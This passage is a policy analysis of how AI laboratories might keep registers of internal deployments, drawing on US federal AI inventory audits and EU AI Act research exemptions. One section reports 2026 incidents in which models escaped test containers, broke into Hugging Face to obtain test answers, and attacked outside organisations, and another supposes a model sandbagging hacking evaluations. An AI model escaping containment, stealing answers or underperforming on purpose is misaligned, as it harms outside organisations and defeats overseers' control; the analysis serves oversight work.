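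The Veterans Affairs explanation is the most useful for designing a laboratory's register. The options at the time were "planned" and three lengths of time in production. OMB's 2025 form has a menu of four stages, from pre-deployment to retired. A menu prevents answers outside the list, but an official whose system fits none of the options may pick a wrong one, and an auditor using GAO's method would not notice.

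Laboratories would often struggle to class a model as either in development or deployed, as the federal form requires, because it can be both at once. Anthropic has said that its Mythos Preview model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Two separate fields would work better, one for whether the laboratory is still training the model and one for whether staff rely on it in their work.

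GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories, but progress was slow. Homeland Security responded in March 2024 with its 2023 inventory, and GAO found that gaps remained.

A regulator could easily run the same kind of check on a laboratory's register without access to the laboratory's systems. Software can find blank fields, invalid answers and identical descriptions in minutes. Near-duplicates are harder to find, particularly if entries lack permanent identifiers. The check would be worth running every time a laboratory submitted its register, but it would not show whether the entries were true.

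### An entry that its operators did not consider AI

A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), traced two Homeland Security entries back to the people who ran the systems. In 2022 the department's component agencies had proposed listing 79 AI uses in the inventory. The department's chief technology office removed those the rules excluded, such as sensitive or purely research uses, and published 21.

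Two of the 21 concerned cybersecurity. Automated Scoring and Feedback rates how much confidence to place in reports of cyber threats. Automated PII Detection flags personal information in those reports for an analyst to review. Both are parts of Automated Indicator Sharing, a system through which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency exchanges information on threats with companies and other governments. Homeland Security listed two parts of one system as separate entries, while Justice listed many different litigation tools as a single entry.

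GAO planned to study both tools. In July 2023, after a series of interviews and document requests, staff at the cybersecurity agency told the auditors that they had not developed the scoring tool as AI and did not consider it AI. The chief technology office said it had listed the tool because the tool met the broad definition in the 2020 order. Agency staff also said they did not understand the process for removing an entry. The tool was still on the public list in November 2023.

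GAO treated the entry as an error and said that it raised doubts about the reliability of the whole inventory. Whether it was an error is less clear, because GAO's own report describes the scoring tool as "a predictive model", which could fall within several of the government's definitions of AI, and the auditors relied largely on what the operators told them. GAO's stronger finding is that the department's chief technology office left each component to decide whether its own system was AI, although the office did compare descriptions with the legal definition and speak to experts. Some components did not reply when the office asked them to revise their entries. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to start verifying submissions.

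A central safety team at a laboratory would also depend on engineers to report AI uses. One engineer might regard a script that sends a model hundreds of requests overnight as ordinary software and never report it, while a colleague lists something similar as an agent. The laboratory would need to give one person the authority to decide such cases, record the reasons and remove entries that do not belong.

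### One line for common tools

OMB lets agencies report routine uses collectively because AI is now so common in office software that OMB considers it impractical to list each instance separately. If many offices use AI in the same way, the agency can report that use once.

Completed forms contain little information as a result. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) is a small agency that rules on workplace safety disputes. Its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) has columns for the use, examples of commercial products, a yes or no answer, the product's name and an estimated number of licences or users. For "Generating code using AI", the form lists Poolside and GitHub Copilot as examples, and the commission answered no.

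The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) names Microsoft's M365 Copilot and gives the number of users as "1-100". Copilot appears in nine of the inventory's 11 lines, including those for sorting email, drafting documents and searching for information. The commission found no uses that needed an individual entry. A count of individual entries would therefore include the 102 Copilot uses that Government Executive found across the government but leave out the commission's.

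The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* likewise treats coding assistance as a routine use that does not need reporting project by project. If a laboratory filled in the same line, it would enter "yes", the name of its own model and a large number of users. That accurate answer would cover both a tool that completes lines of code as an engineer types and an agent that rewrites the software for training the next model.

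OMB's exception for high-impact uses would probably not help. That label depends on decisions that affect people, and an agent that edits training software does not normally make decisions about anyone, though its work may later affect millions of people through the model it helps build.

A laboratory could report uses collectively when the AI only makes suggestions, an employee accepts or rejects each one, and the work does not feed into the training or testing of another model. Every other use would need its own entry. OMB sorts common uses by activity, which works when activity is a fair guide to risk, but in a laboratory the system's permissions and where its work goes are better guides.

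### Models that are also public

Researchers disagree about which of a laboratory's uses of AI count as internal deployments. Stix and colleagues, like Kwon and Casper, limit the term to AI systems available only inside the company. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out important uses of models that the laboratory also sells. They would include any model that carries out "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the laboratory's research, development or infrastructure. The tasks they list are AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure.

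Charnock and colleagues argue that, for most purposes, it does not matter whether customers can use the same model. If an agent is editing training software, outsiders will want to know how much freedom it has and what controls are in place, and releasing the model to the public changes neither. Under the narrower definition, a laboratory might be able to delete an entry from its register on the day it released the model, even though its agents were still doing the same work.

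Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between a model and a system. Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models, but the definition they reject refers to AI systems. Stix and colleagues use "system" for a model plus additions such as prompts and searchable databases. If a laboratory connects a public model to its private code and lets it start training runs, the result is arguably a system that no customer can use. Kwon and Casper open with an example of such a system, in which Claude Code, a coding tool that Anthropic also sells, has access to the company's own code and infrastructure.

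On that reading, the narrower definition covers much of what Charnock and colleagues want to include. But a laboratory that preferred a short register could read it more narrowly and list only unreleased models. The definition based on privileged tasks is safer because it does not depend on how the laboratory reads it. It also fits the state laws better, since they refer to a laboratory's "internal use" of its models and do not require the models to be private.

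The task-based definition also has a gap. Kwon and Casper mention that companies might use advanced AI to study their users' private behaviour or to make their products more engaging. Neither activity is on the list of privileged tasks, so an unreleased model that did only this work would fall outside the definition. Charnock and colleagues reply that a model available only inside a company is very likely to do privileged tasks as well. That is plausible for a company whose whole business is AI, but less so for one that also runs a social network.

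Charnock and colleagues also accept that unreleased models carry particular risks. Outsiders find it harder to assess what such a model can do, and therefore how much damage a thief could cause with it. They would study unreleased models as a separate category. A register could address both concerns by including a use if the model is unreleased or the task is privileged, with one field to record whether the model is unreleased and another to record whether the task is privileged.

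### Counting one coding agent

To see how much the choice of unit matters, suppose a laboratory has built one coding agent, which three teams use on two versions of the underlying model.

| Team | Task | Model | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Fix bugs | Version 1, also on sale | Suggest changes for a person to approve |
| Training | Fix bugs | Version 2, unreleased | Change code and start training runs without approval |
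| Training | Prepare training data | Version 1, also on sale | Suggest changes for a person to approve |
| Evaluation | Write safety tests for the next model | Version 2, unreleased | Change code without approval |

If the laboratory counts models, it has two entries. The Version 2 entry would cover both the training and evaluation teams, so a reader would not know that only one of them lets the agent start training runs.

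Counting by use gives three entries: fixing bugs, preparing data and writing tests. The "fixing bugs" entry would then combine two different agents. A person approves every change the product team's agent makes, while the training team's agent works without approval on the software that produces the next model. The entry might well describe the product team's agent, which is the safer of the two, because its use is more ordinary.

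Counting by team also gives three entries. The training team's entry would combine a supervised task on a public model with an unsupervised task on an unreleased one. Separate entries for the training and evaluation teams would also make it easy to miss that both rely on Version 2. If Version 2 had a hidden flaw, it could damage the next model and weaken the tests meant to catch that damage.

There are also three permission sets: suggesting changes, changing code, and both changing code and starting training runs. A register organised by permissions would draw attention to the agents with the most freedom. But it would put fixing bugs for the product team in the same entry as preparing training data, because a person approves the changes in both. If that person misses a mistake in a bug fix, customers get a faulty app, whereas a missed mistake in the training data may end up in the next model.

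Three of the four methods produce the same total from different groupings, so two laboratories could each report three uses but be counting quite different things. The rules on scope would also change the total. OMB's collective list would reduce all four rows to one line. The narrower definition of internal deployment, if the laboratory applied it to models, would keep only the two rows for Version 2. The definition based on privileged tasks would keep three rows and drop the product team's row.

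The most practical unit is probably a combination of task and permissions, with teams and model versions as fields. The example would then have four entries. If another team began using Version 1 to suggest bug fixes, the laboratory would add that team to the first entry. If the team later let the agent change code without approval, the laboratory would have to create a new entry. This approach is close to the Justice Department's rule for combining entries, but it adds permissions as a condition. The federal form could not support it because the form lacks fields for permissions and model versions.

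Such a register would take work to set up, and Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a laboratory has to build and reconcile an inventory. Permissions may also differ slightly between employees, and a separate entry for each variation would make the register unreadable. The laboratory could sort permissions into a few levels, though this would hide some differences within each level.

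No choice of unit fully solves the problem of agents that use other agents. The training team's agent might hand part of a job to the evaluation team's, and together they could do something that neither entry describes. Kwon and Casper argue that such connections make it hard to say where one internal system ends and another begins. Each entry could at least list the entries for other agents that its agent can call.

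Charnock and colleagues considered asking laboratories to disclose how many internal deployments were active at any one time, but gave this a lower priority than the models' tasks, their level of autonomy and how staff monitor them. The example supports that judgement, since a regulator would learn more from the training team's bug-fixing entry alone than from any of the totals.

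## The exemption for research

If the laboratory in the coding-agent example could leave research out of its register, three of its four entries might disappear. Fixing the software that trains the next model, preparing training data and writing safety tests all arguably count as research. Only the product team's bug fixes, which a person approves one by one, would remain. Federal agencies have had a research exemption since 2020, and changes in how they apply it have shifted some agencies' inventory totals by hundreds of entries.

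### The federal rule

Under OMB's 2025 instructions, agencies do not list AI that they use for basic or applied research. They must still list a research use if it aims to develop a particular AI application for the agency, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has an approved agreement to move it into operations. A general study of how well AI reads medical scans could stay off the list, but a study meant to produce a scan reader for the agency's own hospitals would need an entry.

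The exemption is easier to use than it looks. OMB advises agencies to list a use when in doubt, but that advice does not cover the exclusions. An agency may also delete an earlier entry that no longer meets the criteria, apparently without first listing it as retired for a year. An official can therefore remove a use from the inventory by reclassifying it as research, and a reader would notice only by comparing the new file with the old one.

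The original exemption, in the 2020 order, was broader and covered everything related to research and development, according to GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), its audit of the 2022 inventories. But agencies were also supposed to list planned uses, so an agency building its own AI tool could reasonably list the project as a planned use or leave it out as development. By 2025 OMB had dropped the word "development" from the exemption and required agencies to list research aimed at their own applications.

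### NASA and the Energy Department

NASA reported 390 AI uses for fiscal year 2022, more than any other agency. It disclosed 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. When FedScoop asked about the increase in 2025, NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren said there had been no major change in the agency's strategy or actual use of AI. NASA had started including research uses it had not previously reported, following "changes in reporting requirements and feedback from the 2024 submissions".

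The earlier fall is harder to explain. Neither GAO nor FedScoop gives a figure for 2023, so the drop from 390 to 18 may have taken one year or two. The 2022 total also included any uses that NASA withheld from the public. GAO had found that nine agencies, including NASA, listed a total of 277 research entries against the rules, and it recommended that NASA correct its inventory. NASA may have responded by deleting its research entries, which would have followed the rules but made its inventory much less informative.

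The Energy Department's list grew in 2023, which the department attributed to a clarification of what counted as research and development. The list shrank in 2024, then grew by 330% to 340 uses in 2025, which implies a 2024 total of about 79. FedScoop does not report how much of the 2025 increase came from research. NASA added 407 entries that year, more than a quarter of the government's total increase.

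A laboratory's register could shrink in the same way even if all its agents kept working. The simplest protection is to require the laboratory to report how many uses it has left out as research. If NASA had published that number in 2024, readers would probably have seen several hundred exempt uses beside the 18 listed ones.

### What a laboratory could leave out

Dooren also told FedScoop that most of NASA's AI stays in research because of the strict safety standards for human spaceflight. So at NASA, the research label often means that a system cannot yet hurt anyone. The label is much less reassuring at an AI lab, where a research agent may be able to change training software or start training runs from its first day.

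Research can be hard to separate from operations. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, is a coding agent that designs algorithms, which is research by any ordinary definition. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), the company reported that AlphaEvolve had made its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. A register that exempted research could therefore omit a system that had already changed how Google trains its models.

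OMB's exceptions to the exemption would require entries for only some of these uses. An agent that helps develop a coding tool for the laboratory's own staff would need an entry. If the same agent helped train a general-purpose model for sale, the laboratory could argue that it needed no entry because the model was neither a particular application nor for the laboratory's own use. The exception for decisions about individuals would rarely apply to an agent that edits code.

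The exception for an approved move into operations suits agencies with formal procedures for adopting software. But staff at an AI lab may start relying on a model that is still in development, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview, and no agreement would mark the change.

### The EU's two exemptions

The AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. The first exemption can continue while a system is in use, but the second ends once the system goes into service.

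Pistillo finds Kwon and Casper's argument from Recital 97 persuasive and adds two other ways the act could cover internal deployment. The act applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, wherever the developer is based, and to foreign companies if people in the EU use a system's output. An American laboratory might therefore come under the act if it ran a research agent in California and sent the results to its staff in Paris.

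Pistillo is less sure about a further argument, that using a model inside a business counts as placing it on the market. The European Commission's guidelines give this some support, since the law firm Freshfields includes use for internal processes in its summary of the Commission's examples. But this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and leaves little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

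Another argument is that if the act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, a laboratory would have duties for its weaker, specialised tools but none for its most capable models.

The opposing case starts with Article 3(63) of the act, whose definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also makes an exception for some internal use. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's guide to the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI), advises that purely internal models are generally out of scope if they are not essential for providing a product or service and do not affect individuals' rights.

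That limit is difficult to apply to research agents. An agent that writes much of the code for a laboratory's next commercial model is hard to call inessential to the product. The laboratory has a better claim to the exemption if the agent explores ideas that may never reach a product. Since one agent can do both in the same week, whether it is exempt would depend on records of what it did.

The exemption in Article 2(6) looks narrow. A company must build and deploy the system solely for science, and few frontier models would qualify, because laboratories train them for many purposes. Under Recital 25, other systems used in research remain subject to the act. But Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo notes an open question about the "or". A laboratory might put a general-purpose model inside a system built only for research and claim the exemption for both.

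The act does not define scientific research but contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. To tell them apart, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Research to develop a product or scale up its manufacture counts as product-oriented.

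By analogy, Pistillo would exempt "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it. He would also exempt models trained for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. The act would still cover work to improve a laboratory's products or training process.

This division is sensible, but it rests on an analogy that the Commission need not accept. Nobody has agreed what a tonne corresponds to in AI research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of the analysis, concedes that the Commission might also exempt research on the scale of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Pistillo notes that other authors have looked instead to EU data protection law, which interprets scientific research broadly enough to include technological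 development and privately funded work. Under that definition, much of a laboratory's work could qualify.

### Agents that left their test environments

These questions became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) explains that an unreleased model got out of its container, reached the internet and broke into the site to obtain the answers to its test. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

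Other companies have had incidents similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test.

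The Commission's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August, took up the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Both companies volunteered documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In its first requests to leading developers, the office asked, among other things, whether they run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

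Bloomberg's sources say formal proceedings against the two companies could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information".

The companies' most obvious defence is the testing exemption. Küsters, who works at the think tank CEP, reads Article 2(8) as exempting tests done before a model reaches the market, and says the duty to report serious incidents is linked to market access. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the office can do about a model that a laboratory is still testing.

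The Commission takes a wider view of developers' duties, telling Tech Policy Press that they apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty.

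The Commission has applied its view to at least one other case. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If a report was required, the Commission cannot consider testing wholly exempt.

The lifecycle argument is strongest for a model that the company eventually releases. Pistillo separates the duty to manage a covered model's risks before release from the question of whether the act covers an internal model at all. If a model never reaches the market or goes into service, the lifecycle duties may not apply to it. OpenAI's internal-only research model could be such a case.

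But if staff already relied on that model for other work, it had arguably gone into service before the test began, and Article 2(8) would no longer protect it. Whether the act applied could therefore depend on when someone in the company first put the model to useful work. The federal form records the date when a use became operational. A laboratory's register should too, and an investigator could check that date against the usage logs.

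### The case for an exemption

Researchers have good reasons to want an exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models and code alongside their papers may face the same duties as Meta or Google, without the time, money or expertise to comply. This is a strong argument for exempting university groups, but a much weaker one for exempting companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the threshold the state laws already use for their main duties.

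Large laboratories have other objections. Their researchers may start and abandon several experiments in a day, and filling in a form for each would slow them down or get them into the habit of doing it carelessly. An entry on an untested idea could also reveal what the laboratory plans to try next. Safety researchers sometimes need to train a model to deceive people to learn how to detect deception, and they might do less of this work if a regulator saw an alarming entry for every such model.

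These reasons support short entries more than they support exempting research entirely. A laboratory could write one line for a whole research programme, giving the team, the most capable model involved and what that model can access. It would need a new line only when one of those changed, and would not have to describe the idea under study.

### Exempting by what a system can reach

The stated purpose of research is a poor test of whether to exempt it altogether. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, the boundaries between laboratory development and real-world testing, and between scientific and commercial aims, are often blurred. A laboratory could instead exempt a system that has no access to the internet, to the company's main code or to the training and testing of other models, since engineers can check permissions more easily than motives.

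The incidents of 2026 show a flaw in that rule. OpenAI's model was supposed to stay in its container, so its permissions were officially limited, and the test would have been exempt until the model broke out. The rule should also require that the model not be good enough at hacking to escape.

| Research activity | Exempt under the federal rule? | Exempt under Article 2(8)? | Exempt if permissions are limited? | Exempt if permissions are limited and the model is a weak hacker? |
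|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a small, deliberately deceptive model on an isolated machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Using an agent to edit the next model's training code | Unclear | No, if the agent is in service | No | No |
| Testing a strong unreleased model's hacking in a closed environment | Unclear | Yes, if the model is not in service | Yes | No |
| The same test with internet access | Unclear | Yes, if the model is not in service | No | No |

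The answers for Article 2(8) follow Pistillo's reading, on which internal use counts as putting a system into service.

Laboratories already test their models' hacking ability, so the second condition would add little work. A model that deliberately underperformed in those tests could still wrongly gain an exemption. A laboratory could limit the damage by ending the exemption for every system built on a model as soon as that model crosses a boundary in any test.

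The AI Office might also be able to require companies to limit their AI systems' internet access. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which safeguards they could require, potentially including such limits until a company fixes its safety problems. To impose them, the office would first need to know which research systems have internet access.

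The combined rule would exempt very little research on frontier models. Models from three leading laboratories broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, so few of their successors are likely to count as weak at hacking. The exemption would mostly help people who study small models, and each frontier research programme would need at least the one-line entry.

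## How uses are found and why some are missed

Even a use that no exemption covers can be missing from an inventory, because federal agencies find most of their AI by asking staff. A central office, such as the chief information officer's, sends a request, or "data call", to each part of the agency. Staff in each part decide which of their systems qualify and describe them, and the central office merges the answers.

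### Losses at each step

The request may not reach everyone who uses AI. For FedScoop's *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem*, a reporter asked large agencies in 2023 how they had compiled their lists. The Environmental Protection Agency, the General Services Administration and the Education Department had sent out data calls. The Labor Department found that its AI centre managed most of the department's uses, and contacted other units to find the rest. The Small Business Administration (SBA) had looked through the computer systems it tracks under a federal security law. Each method can miss some uses. Staff at an AI centre may never hear about a tool that a regional office bought, and a list of computer systems may not show which ones contain AI.

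An inventory can miss uses when only some offices answer. All 45 entries in the Energy Department's 2022 list came from three offices, including 34 from Idaho National Laboratory. The fossil energy office had none, although in 2020 it had advertised "over 60 AI-enabled projects underway". Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, noticed that each of the three offices gave one person as the contact for all its entries. They suspected that the other offices had nobody assigned to the job. Some of the fossil energy office's projects may have ended by 2022 or counted as exempt research, but probably not all.

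Uses are also left out when staff decide what qualifies. The Environmental Protection Agency left out several projects from a 2022 presentation because they were "still in development", a spokesperson told FedScoop. The early rules drew no clear line between planned uses and exempt development, so this answer may or may not have been right. The Transportation Department published an entry saying that air traffic staff were using ChatGPT to help write code, but deleted it and called it an "error" when FedScoop asked about it.

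Merging entries can hide a use without removing it from the inventory. The cybersecurity agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2024) combined its entries on security alerts and unusual network activity. DHS says it merges entries only if they use very similar technology for similar work and have the same oversight and testing. The rule is sensible, but a reader of the combined entry cannot tell if one of the two tools later changes or stops running. A laboratory could avoid this by keeping the original entries under the merged one.

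A laboratory that relied on a data call would probably miss uses in the same places. Its safety team would write to the heads of research teams, who may not know about every script their engineers have connected to a model.

### The Stanford study

Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford tried to find every inventory that the 2020 order required agencies to publish. They searched in October and November 2022, about seven months after the deadline. They started with a directory of 278 federal agencies and removed the military, the intelligence agencies and 19 independent regulators, all of which the order exempted. For each of the remaining 220, they checked the recommended web address, ran a general web search, searched the agency's own site and looked in the government's AI.gov library.

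| Agencies | No inventory found | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with sub-agencies counted separately | 168 | 220 | 76% |
| All, parent agencies only | 61 | 78 | 78% |
| Over 400 employees, sub-agencies separate | 78 | 125 | 62% |
| Over 400 employees, parent agencies only | 21 | 37 | 57% |
| Known to use AI, sub-agencies separate | 23 | 49 | 47% |
| Known to use AI, large parent agencies only | 11 | 23 | 48% |

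The 76% figure probably overstates how many agencies broke the rules. Many small agencies may have had no AI to report, and the order did not specify whether they had to publish a notice saying so. The last two rows therefore cover only agencies that an earlier survey had found using machine learning in 2019. The table shows that 11 of the 23 large agencies in that group had no inventory. The paper's text instead says that 11 had published one, which would leave 12 (52%) without. On either count, about half of the large agencies known to use AI had no public list.

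The Stanford researchers could see only what was public. GAO's audit of the 2022 inventories found that 20 of 23 large agencies had reported uses to OMB, so some of the lists the researchers could not find may have existed inside the government or appeared soon afterwards.

The most telling omission from the Homeland Security inventory was Customs and Border Protection's use of facial recognition to check travellers entering and leaving the country. The agency had already published six privacy assessments covering these checks and built a public website about the technology, and the inventory listed other uses by the same agency. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA)'s facial recognition programme was also missing when FedScoop checked in 2023. The inventory's only entry for TSA was a tool for assessing COVID-19 risk at airports.

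If a system has its own website, it was probably not left out to hide it. A laboratory could catch such omissions with little effort by comparing its register with documents it already produces, such as security reviews, research papers and the reports it publishes with new models. Any system that appears in those documents but not in the register is worth asking about.

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blamed unclear rules and a shortage of expertise and leadership. They also mentioned that officials may have doubted the order would last, since President Trump signed it after losing the 2020 election. The rules did not specify how to interpret an agency's silence, or whether a department should respond on behalf of its sub-agencies. The definition of AI was broad enough that offices could interpret it differently.

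Reporting has improved since then. At least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation after the researchers released their findings in December 2022. For 2025, 56 agencies published inventories, compared with 17 parent agencies in the Stanford count, although the later rules also cover independent regulators. Agencies that don't use AI must now say so, but the definition of AI is still as broad as before.

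OMB's form asks which bureau within an agency is responsible for each use. A reader can therefore see which bureaus reported uses, but not whether the others answered "none" or never replied. A laboratory should record an answer from every team, including those with nothing to report, with the date and the name of the person who gave it.

### The Small Business Administration

The SBA, which supports small companies with loans and advice, published no AI uses for 2021 to 2024. GAO's May 2026 audit, *AI in Small Business Contracting*, explains what went wrong each year.

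In 2021 the Small Business Administration (SBA) adopted a machine learning tool to detect fraud in pandemic loan programmes. The tool assessed companies' applications for loan forgiveness and automatically cleared those it rated low-risk. The SBA should have listed the tool in its AI inventory, but officials believed until 2023 that they had nothing to report. They told the Government Accountability Office that they had not asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office.

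The Small Business Administration (SBA) had given a different explanation at the time. In May 2023 it said that a search of its computer systems had found no AI uses, but an announcement on its website that month discussed using AI to vet loan applications. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the first phase of the work had focused on how "SBA Program Offices" used AI for their own efficiency. Those offices are separate from the chief information officer's, so the two explanations are hard to reconcile.

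In 2024 the SBA introduced a form for reporting AI uses from anywhere in the agency, which produced an internal list of 21 uses. The agency said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but it never did. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether they had sent the list to OMB. Nobody had documented the decisions, and the staff responsible had left.

The SBA paused all its AI in March 2025. By then, officials said, it had shut down, paused or never deployed each of the 21 uses. The agency published its first list on 12 March 2026, 43 days after OMB's deadline. All seven entries had start dates in 2025, so the list apparently included none of the earlier 21. OMB defines a retired use as one that was in the previous year's inventory, so an agency that skips a year might argue that it never has to list the uses it ended in the meantime. A laboratory that misses a report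 should have to cover the missing period in its next one.

In September 2026, the SBA's inspector general found that the agency's inventory also omitted a fraud-detection pilot using software from the data company Palantir. The SBA had signed a $300,000 contract for the pilot in January, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). Agencies had to submit their 2025 inventories by 22 December, before the contract was signed, which partly excuses the omission. But the SBA published its list about two months after signing the contract, and OMB encourages agencies to keep their public lists current. OMB's rules also cover AI that an agency is still acquiring, so the pilot may have belonged on the list even in December.

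The SBA was not keeping the project secret. In July, the SBA (2026) announced that it was expanding the work and said it used AI to find leads for investigators. The inspector general recommended that the agency set up a process to collect AI uses from all its offices and update the inventory at least once a year. The SBA agreed, though it disputed whether the pilot was high-impact.

The missing 2024 list is the part of the SBA's experience most relevant to laboratories. The SBA had found its AI uses but published no list, because the task depended on a few people who left. A laboratory should assign the register to a permanent role with a named deputy. It should also record when it sent each report and why it excluded any use that staff had proposed.

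### Tools that belong to somebody else

Agencies find it particularly hard to track AI they do not own. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen of them conducted criminal investigations using facial recognition systems owned by states, cities or companies, and 13 of the 14 lacked complete, current information about which systems their staff used.

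One agency told GAO that its employees did not use outside systems, but then polled them and found that they had run more than 1,000 searches. Another agency had to ask its field staff to recall what they had used, and could not promise that the answers were complete. The Postal Inspection Service and the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) said they did not track outside systems because they did not own them.

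These gaps predate the first AI inventories, so they did not violate the inventory rules. But they show that a data call can achieve little when the office answering it has no records to consult.

By March 2026, 11 of the 13 agencies had a way to track these systems, according to GAO. The Secret Service added fields to its incident reports for the system's name, its owner and the date of use. The US Marshals Service required staff to get approval before using a system and recorded each request. The FBI required staff to buy such systems through one technical branch. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives still had no tracking because they were waiting for a final Justice Department policy.

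Some agencies reported no use once tracking began. The IRS investigators said they had not used outside facial recognition since then, and the Capitol Police said their new procedure had recorded none. Staff may have stopped because they now needed permission, or they may have kept using the tools without recording it. A system that relies on staff to make the entries cannot rule out unrecorded use.

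The excuse about ownership could easily come up inside a laboratory. The team that built a model might expect its users to register their uses, while the users assume the builders have already done so. The laboratory should make the team that uses the model responsible for registration. Staff may also use a rival company's model to check code or produce training data, and the laboratory's own computers would hold only a partial record of that use.

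### Uses that the law leaves out

OMB excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the inventory entirely. At other agencies, the national security exclusion covers only AI that is part of a national security system. The same tool for sorting job applications would therefore need an entry at the Agriculture Department but not at the Defense Department.

The Defense Department must report waivers, which excuse a high-impact use from one of the required safeguards. OMB exempts only the intelligence agencies from reporting them. If an agency grants waivers for uses that it withholds from the public, it must still publish the number of those uses. Outsiders can therefore learn that an agency has waived a safeguard, even if they cannot tell which use the waiver covers.

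The Justice Department has to publish an inventory, but legal limits affect what it can include. Its 2025 inventory has 315 entries. Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, writes that the department called the list incomplete and said it had withheld some information because of legal restrictions on sharing. The department also said it preferred to publish part of an affected entry rather than withhold all of it. "Incomplete" may therefore mostly mean that details are missing, but the public file does not show whether any uses were left out entirely.

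A laboratory may want to leave an entire team out of its inventory, such as one that does classified work for a government or is preparing an unannounced model. That would copy the weakest part of the federal system, because the inventory would omit the team's routine uses as well as its secret ones. The laboratory could instead redact sensitive details within each entry and have someone outside the team keep the full version.

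### What automatic discovery would fix

Automatic discovery means searching computer records for AI use instead of asking people about it. It would help with some causes of missing entries much more than others.

| Cause | Federal example | Would automatic discovery help? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | An agency denied using outside facial recognition, then found over 1,000 searches | Yes, if the agency can get the records |
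| Unclear rules | The Environmental Protection Agency left out projects "still in development" | Partly; it would find the projects, but someone must decide whether they count |
| Staff turnover | The SBA never published its 2024 list | Partly; it could rebuild a lost list but not make anyone publish it |
| Legal exclusion | The Defense Department has no inventory | No |
| Concealment | None proven in the cases above | Only if those hiding the use cannot avoid or change the records |

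None of these cases shows an official leaving out a use to hide it. The Transportation Department's deletion looks the most suspicious, but the department's explanation may be true, since the entry may have described something that never happened. Successful concealment would be hard to detect, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that concealment is rare.

Laboratories have stronger reasons than agencies to conceal their uses of AI, but ignorance of those uses may still be the more common problem. A laboratory's own records would also help more with ignorance than with concealment.

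### Searching a laboratory's records

Suppose the evaluation team from the earlier coding-agent example forgot to register its agent, which uses the unreleased Version 2 to write safety tests for the next model. Four kinds of record could reveal the omission.

Access records list the people and programs that have permission to use each model. They would show that one of the evaluation team's programs can use Version 2, although the register has no entry for it. But permission does not prove use, and if the laboratory lets every engineer use Version 2, the list will be too long to help. Access records also miss people who borrow a colleague's account.

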